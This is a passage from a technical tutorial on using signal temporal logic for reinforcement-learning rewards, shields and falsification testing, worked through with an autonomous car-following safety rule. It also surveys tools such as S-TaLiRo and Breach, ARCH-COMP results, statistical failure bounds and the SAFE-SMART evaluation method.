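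Rewarding intermediate steps can also lead an agent to stop partway through a task. In the second test, a cart had to balance a pole while moving first to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The agent earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some agents went to A and stayed on the left for the rest of the episode, collecting 2 points per step. They finished with about 800 points, when about 3,000 were possible.

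The remedy was to end the episode when a formula describing the stalling became true: F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0), where x is the cart's position. This can happen no earlier than step 400 of 500, so an agent that stalls loses at most about 200 points. That penalty was still enough for all ten training runs to reach about 3,000 points. However, the designer first had to notice the stalling, and in another task the agent will get stuck somewhere else.

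Bozkurt and colleagues construct the machine from the formula automatically. For the rule in φ without an end time, it works like this:

1. One state watches for gaps below 5 m. It starts with a weight of 1.
2. At each sample below 5 m, half of this weight moves to a new clock set to zero.
3. If the gap reaches 10 m before the clock passes 2 s, the clock's weight moves to an accepting state and stays there.
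4. If the clock passes 2 s first, its weight is lost for good.
5. At each step, the machine pays a fixed amount, such as 0.1, times the weight in the watching and accepting states.

In the running example, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 at every step except t = 3 and t = 4, when the recovery is still pending and the reward is 0.05. If the recovery fails, the reward stays at 0.05. In the full version, a gap near a threshold counts as partly above and partly below it, so the agent also has a reason to keep a margin.

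Halving the weight is a drawback on long drives. After ten samples below 5 m, all with successful recoveries, less than 0.1% of the weight is left for new close approaches, so a later violation barely changes the reward. Memory is limited too. Bozkurt and colleagues store up to 50 clocks and treat any further one as a violation. At 100 samples a second, a close approach could exceed that limit in about half a second.

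They prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But according to the proof, a return of 1 requires all of the weight to be in the watching and accepting states at every step. A car that drops to 4 m and recovers in time has a return below 1, so the guarantee covers only policies that satisfy φ vacuously.

The case for the method therefore rests on experiments in five simulated environments, from the cart and pole to a robotic hand. The agent had to move a signal above 3 and then below −3, return it to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit, and always keep it between −6 and 6. The comparison agents received the running robustness as their reward. Some stored the last 5, 50 or 500 values, and others used a recurrent network, which learns what to store.

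Without the 30-step deadline, the agent trained with the reward machine reached a 100% satisfaction rate in most environments, and the comparison agents were competitive only on one of the robot arms. With the deadline, the comparison agents did much worse, while the reward-machine agent still reached or came close to 100%. The comparison agents differ from it in both memory and reward, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. The result is still good evidence against training on running robustness when a formula contains deadlines.

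### How maximising robustness goes wrong

Even with a perfect memory, the agent tries to maximise its robustness score rather than just satisfy the requirement. If the gap stays at d metres throughout, the robustness of φ is d − 5, so a car that follows well at 12 m scores 7, while one that has dropped back to 45 m scores 40.

Averaging over random outcomes makes this worse. Suppose a policy keeps 45 m in half of its runs and fails a recovery by 1 m in the other half. Its mean robustness is 19.5, so it scores higher than the policy that always keeps 12 m, even though it violates φ half the time. Bozkurt and colleagues reject expected robustness as a training goal for this reason, and instead maximise the probability of satisfaction and use robustness only for evaluation.

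Adding a task reward that penalizes the agent by w points per metre of gap does not produce sensible driving for any w, because robustness and the penalty both change linearly with the gap. For a steady gap of d metres, the total reward is d − 5 − wd. If w is below 1, the agent still gains by falling behind, and if w is above 1, its best gap is zero, which is a collision.

**Capping the score.** If the reward stops rising at a robustness of 2, all steady gaps of 7 m or more get the same reward, so a cap alone gives the car no incentive to close a 45 m gap either. Combining the cap with a per-metre penalty w between 0 and 1 makes 7 m the best steady gap. The exponential reward levels off gradually without an added cap, and in the table above it is almost the same at 12 m as at 45 m. With a penalty of 0.1 points per metre, its best steady gap is about 8.9 m.

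Capping reduces the safety margin, because the agent gets no extra reward for robustness above the cap. The cap should therefore be larger than the expected errors in sensing and control. Bozkurt and colleagues provide some evidence of this reduction. A version of their machine that only distinguishes true from false had nearly the same satisfaction rates as the full version, but usually lower robustness.

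Using the minimum as the reward also hides progress. Suppose an early policy fails two recoveries in a drive, one by 3 m and one by 1 m, so its robustness is −3. If it learns to complete the second recovery, its robustness is still −3 and its reward doesn't change. With the exponential reward and β = 1, this improvement reduces the total penalty by about 10%, but with β = 10 the reduction is only about one part in 500 million. A large β therefore makes the reward nearly flat again, while a small β allows many moments of mediocre robustness to outweigh a violation.

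Every moment counts towards the averaged measures described earlier, but Ahmad's evidence for them comes from path planning. For reinforcement learning, he uses a related logic and potential-based reward shaping. The agent keeps its ordinary reward and also receives γP(s′) − P(s), where P measures progress towards satisfying the formula. Over a run, these extra rewards cancel except for the first and last values of P, so the agent gains nothing by driving away and coming back. The shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

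The ordinary reward then has to express the goal by itself. Ahmad's method also needs a network that predicts the rest of the trajectory, and he lists the quality of its predictions as a limitation. On a simulated lunar lander, training was faster with shaping and a pretrained policy than with shaping alone.

An agent that always keeps a 7 m gap satisfies φ vacuously and never learns to recover when another car cuts in and leaves only 4 m. The designer can detect this problem by counting close approaches, as in the earlier vacuity tests, and then start some episodes at 4 m. The car ahead must leave room for a recovery in these episodes, or the agent is penalised for failures it couldn't prevent.

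### Reward, shield or both

A robustness-based reward makes sense when the agent trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and no available model is good enough to build a shield. For φ, a capped robustness score combined with a task reward is a reasonable start. If the task has several stages or deadlines, a reward machine is better. None of these rewards makes a violation impossible, so a system that must never violate its specification needs a shield.

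Some projects don't need a robustness reward at first. Bernini and colleagues compared more than 16,000 configurations for training a quadcopter controller with an ordinary reward, and used an STL variant only to judge the finished controllers. They considered existing STL training methods too memory-intensive, too approximate or too closely tied to Q-learning. Because training doesn't use the STL score, an engineer can change the formula without retraining, and the agent can't learn to exploit the score.

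When a shield enforces the formula during training, the reward can mainly measure task performance, as in the work of Yüksel and colleagues. Combining a shield with a robustness-based reward is less well explored. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues mention shielding only as future work, for example to stop a car from accelerating when another car is too close ahead.

A policy that trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at a gap of 6 m and the shield brakes instead. If the learning algorithm stores the proposed command with the reward that followed, the policy learns to accelerate at 6 m. If the algorithm stores the corrected command, as Yüksel and colleagues do, the policy can learn to brake. But the policy still never experiences the consequences of a mistake, and it gets little practice at the small gaps that the shield prevented.

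Missing experience can be a serious problem. In Kim and colleagues' four-agent test, the unshielded agents often collided because they had never learned to avoid each other.

A small penalty for each correction by the shield encourages the policy to output safe commands itself. The penalty is another weight that someone has to choose. If it is too high, the car learns to stay so far back that the shield never has to act.

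It is safest to deploy the policy with the shield it was trained with. If the shield might fail or someone plans to remove it, the engineer should first run the policy in simulation without the shield and measure the satisfaction rate. The number of corrections per hour is a useful early sign of dependence on the shield, since a policy that needs a correction every few seconds has not learned to meet the safety requirement by itself.

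## Testing the shielded system before relying on it

Whoever accepts or rejects a shielded car needs to know whether it can still violate φ, how often it does so in ordinary use, and how much the shield reduces comfort and speed. Every test should use the complete system, with the shield on and with realistic sensor errors and computing delays, because the shield changes which situations the car gets into.

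### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the formula. A program varies what the car doesn't control, such as the starting gap and how hard the car ahead brakes, and simulates the result. Robustness usually falls as a run gets closer to a violation, so an optimiser can use it to decide what to try next. For the car-following rule, the search could go like this:

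1. The engineer sets the ranges, for example a starting gap of 10 to 40 m and braking by the car ahead of up to 8 m/s², beginning between 0 and 4 s.
2. The program simulates a few dozen combinations spread over these ranges and computes the robustness of φ for each.
3. It fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. It simulates the combinations that could plausibly have the lowest robustness.
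5. It adds the new results, refits the model and repeats, until a run has negative robustness or the simulation budget runs out.

Maqbool and Roßmann (2023), in *Finding Needles in Haystack*, used such a loop to find dangerous situations in which another car cuts in from the left. They varied the other car's starting position, its relative speed and the moment it changed lanes. After 64 simulations on a regular grid, the optimiser chose six more rounds of ten simulations. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below one second. All dangerous runs got the same score, so the search looked for many kinds of dangerous cut-in instead of converging on the worst one. They then fitted a probability distribution to the dangerous region. An engineer who has changed a shield can draw new tests from such a distribution, which is a stricter check than replaying the one failure that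 prompted the change.

Masking can mislead the search because the robustness of φ can stay the same as the cars come closer to a collision, which gives the optimiser no signal that they are closer.

### Tools and the annual competition

The two established tools are S-TaLiRo and Breach, and many newer ones build on them. The ARCH workshop's falsification competition compares such tools every year on shared models, including an automatic gearbox, a column of five cars and a pacemaker. Eight tools took part in the edition reported in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. For four of the tools and plain random testing, the table shows how many of the ten trials found a violation when all had to use the same input format.

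| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, vehicle speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| a timed rule linking the gaps at both ends of the column of cars | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

ARIsTEO builds on S-TaLiRo and searches a fast approximation of the model, which helps when one simulation takes hours. ForeSee builds on Breach and avoids comparing margins in different units. CRLFal trains an agent to cause violations, using a reward based on the causation monitors described earlier, and used only 100 simulations per trial. GLLMPro uses a language model, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, to choose which inputs to try next. Its first simulation violated the speed limit in every trial, presumably because full throttle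 is an obvious guess, but it did worse than random testing on the gap rule.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a best tool. Random testing found a violation in all ten trials for nine of the ten gearbox requirements, so it makes sense to start with random testing and then use at least two tools that search in different ways.

Any violation a tool reports needs a second check. The organisers re-evaluate the submitted inputs with a separate program, and they could not confirm some results from FalCAuN, a tool that ignores what the signal does between sample points. In another case the violation was real, but the export had rounded a throttle angle from just below the limit of 61.2 degrees up to the limit itself, which made the input invalid. Test inputs should therefore be stored at full precision.

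### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a violation is weak evidence that a system is safe. One requirement in the competition is that the pressure in a steam condenser stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a violation. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year earlier, a tool called FReaK found one in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, so a reviewer who saw only that year's results could have thought the condenser was safe.

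The input format also affects whether testing finds violations. One gearbox rule requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it. Random testing found a violation of this rule in one trial out of ten with one input format and in all ten with another. In a car-following test, if the car ahead can change its braking only every five seconds, the test will never simulate a driver who taps the brakes twice in two seconds.

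Some tools try to estimate how much a search might have missed. Part-X, an algorithm in the Python version of S-TaLiRo, estimates the share of all inputs that violate a requirement and gives a 95% upper bound. For the speed rule in the table, the bound is about 0.06%. But for a rule that keeps all four gaps in the column above 7.5, the printed upper bound is zero, even though Part-X found violations in all ten trials. A bound of zero from this method therefore doesn't justify accepting a system.

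### How many random runs

To estimate how often the car fails, the tester draws runs at random from the conditions expected in use. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When every run succeeds, setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Violations found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed to claim less than 1% |
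|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3/n | 299 |
| 1 | about 4.7/n | 473 |
| 2 | about 6.3/n | 628 |

The F-16 shield's 20 successes in 20 runs under moderate stress are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The bound applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. In the competition, ten trials of 1,500 random simulations each produced no violation of the speed rule, so fewer than about 0.02% of random inputs violate it. That figure is a poor guide to how often real drivers would violate the rule, because random throttle settings almost never stay high for 20 seconds, while a driver joining a motorway may well keep the pedal down that long.

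The count of runs is also easy to inflate:

- Three hundred samples from one drive are one run, and so are 300 repeats with the same random seed.
- Runs from a falsification search don't count, because the optimiser chose them.
- The tester has to fix n in advance. After any change to the policy, shield or formula, the count starts again.
- Vacuous runs don't count as tests of recovery. If only 30 of 300 successful runs included a close approach, the upper bound on failed recoveries is about 10%.

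The length of a run also matters. If each run lasts a minute, a failure rate of 1% per run means a violation in about 45% of hour-long drives, so "under 1%" is a very weak claim for a car in daily use.

### Satisfaction rate and the distribution of robustness

Mean robustness is a poor summary of test results because a few large positive values can outweigh many violations. Bernini and colleagues tested their quadcopter controllers over 100 episodes. One rule was that the turn rate must not overshoot a new command by more than 10% of the commanded change. One of their best controllers overshot by only 0.5% on average, yet it broke the rule for about 3.5% of commands. The 6.2% listed in their table as this controller's maximum overshoot also hides the violations, because it is the average of each episode's maximum.

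The satisfaction rate counts every violation equally, whether a recovery falls 1 cm short or ends in a crash. A test report should therefore give the satisfaction rate with its upper bound on failures, and also the lowest robustness in any run and a few low percentiles of robustness, both with units.

### SAFE-SMART

Sanano and colleagues propose that regulators use satisfaction rates and robustness values to judge robots whose software they can't inspect. In their method, SAFE-SMART, a regulator writes the safety rules in STL, records 100 runs and computes the robustness of each rule on each run. The developer receives the satisfaction rate and two metrics. The Total Robustness Value (TRV) is the sum of the 100 values, and the Largest Robustness Value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest value. The developer then changes the training reward, and the regulator tests the new version.

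They tried one such cycle on the Mario Kart driver from earlier and another on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach random targets among fixed obstacles.

| Rule | Satisfaction rate, before → after | Sum (TRV) | Lowest value (LRV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Kart: return to the track | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
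| Kart: lap deadline | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% → 54% | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% → 67% | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

Like the mean, the sum can be positive even when some runs violate the rule. Before retraining, the robot's obstacle rule had a positive sum although 55 of the 100 runs violated it. The retrained kart's sum for the speed limit was 1,008, although 17 runs exceeded the limit.

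How informative the lowest value is depends on the predicate used to compute it. The figures for the track rule fit a score of 1 for every run that complied and −19 for every run that didn't, since 8 − 92 × 19 = −1,740 and 99 − 19 = 80. A lowest value of −19 therefore means only that at least one run failed, not how long the kart stayed off the track. For the speed rule, the lowest value is useful because it gives the size of the worst violation. The worst run after retraining was 10 metres per minute too fast, or 0.6 km/h over a limit of 54 km/h, which makes the 17% of violating runs look much less alarming.

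Sanano and colleagues report that the robot improved by 300%, 200% and 49%. A regulator would still have to reject the retrained robot, because it violated each of its rules in at least a third of the runs. It is also unclear how much the feedback helped, because the retrained version got a few hundred more episodes on top of the original 500, along with the new reward. A version with the extra training and the old reward would have separated the two effects. On a real TurtleBot3 at half speed, the retrained version reached a goal that the first had often missed, though it turned more often than in simulation. Sanano and colleagues give no STL scores for these real runs.

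Each cycle takes considerable time, and nobody can predict how many a robot will need. Sanano and colleagues also warn that the method works poorly for rules about situations that rarely occur in the recordings. All the kart runs used the same empty track and differed only because of randomness in the policy. The 100 laps completed in time therefore put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for that track, but provide no evidence about a track with other karts on it.

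### Measuring the shield

A regulator could score a shielded robot in the same way, but the scores wouldn't show how much the shield had to intervene. To show that, the system has to log the proposed command, the applied command, the computing time and the predicted robustness at every step. The tester should also repeat the same scenarios with the shield off to measure how much the shield reduces task performance.

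| Measurement | Bad reading | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| interventions per hour | a correction every few seconds | the policy if those situations were risky, otherwise the formula or the shield's error margin |
| interventions per hour | none in any test | the tests, which may be too easy, or the shield's connection to the controls |
| size of corrections | rare, but usually full braking | the shield's lookahead or its motion model, since it acts too late |
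| longest computing time | longer than one control step | the shield's solver, or a formula with long time windows |
| steps with no safe action | any | the formula, the model or the shield's search |
| task performance | much slower trips than without the shield | a formula that is too strict, or too large an error margin |
| violations after the shield predicted safety | any | the motion model or the sensors |

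Computing time needs to be measured on the vehicle's own processor. The longest time matters more than the average because one late command can cause a violation.

When the shield finds no safe action, the log can help locate the fault. The engineer runs a solver on the recorded state to search for a safe command without a time limit. If the solver finds one, the shield's search was at fault. If it finds none, the engineer steps back through the recording to the last moment when a safe command existed. If the shield let an unsafe command through then, its model or lookahead is the likely cause. If there was no safe command even at the start, either the formula is impossible to satisfy or the scenario breaks the shield's assumptions. The test should also record what the car did next, since the fallback is part of the system.

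To test behaviour under sensor error, the simulator adds bias, noise, delay and missing readings to what the shield receives, but evaluates φ on the true gap. Suppose the sensor reads 1.5 m too high during the running example. When it shows that the gap has recovered to 11 m, the true gap is only 9.5 m, so φ is false even though the shield and any monitor using the same sensor report success. The tester increases each error until violations appear and compares that level with the errors the real sensor makes. On a road test, measuring the true gap requires a second, more accurate sensor that the shield doesn't use.

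### Harms that no formula mentions

A shield can cause an accident while satisfying φ. If it makes the car brake hard to widen the gap ahead, the car behind may run into it, and φ has no signal for the car behind. The formula checks described earlier can catch some omissions, but the people who wrote the formula tend to look for dangers they already had in mind.

Someone who didn't write the formula, and preferably hasn't read it, should therefore design the last test. For the car, this tester might list harms such as contact with any object, near misses with cyclists, braking that could injure a passenger, and stopping in a moving lane. The simulator measures each of these without using φ. The tester then sorts every run by whether φ held and whether any of these harms occurred.

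| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| φ held | the intended result | a requirement is missing |
| φ violated | φ may be too strict | the shield failed |

The earlier crash trace that satisfies φ belongs in the top right cell, and the two cars waiting at a traffic light belong in the bottom left.

A falsification tool can search the top right cell directly by minimising the distance to the nearest object of any kind, rather than the robustness of φ, and keeping only runs in which φ holds. Someone should also watch a random sample of the runs with the highest robustness, since nobody investigating violations would open them. If any of these tests reveals a harm, the formula needs a new requirement, the shield has to enforce it, and the count of 300 clean runs restarts from zero.
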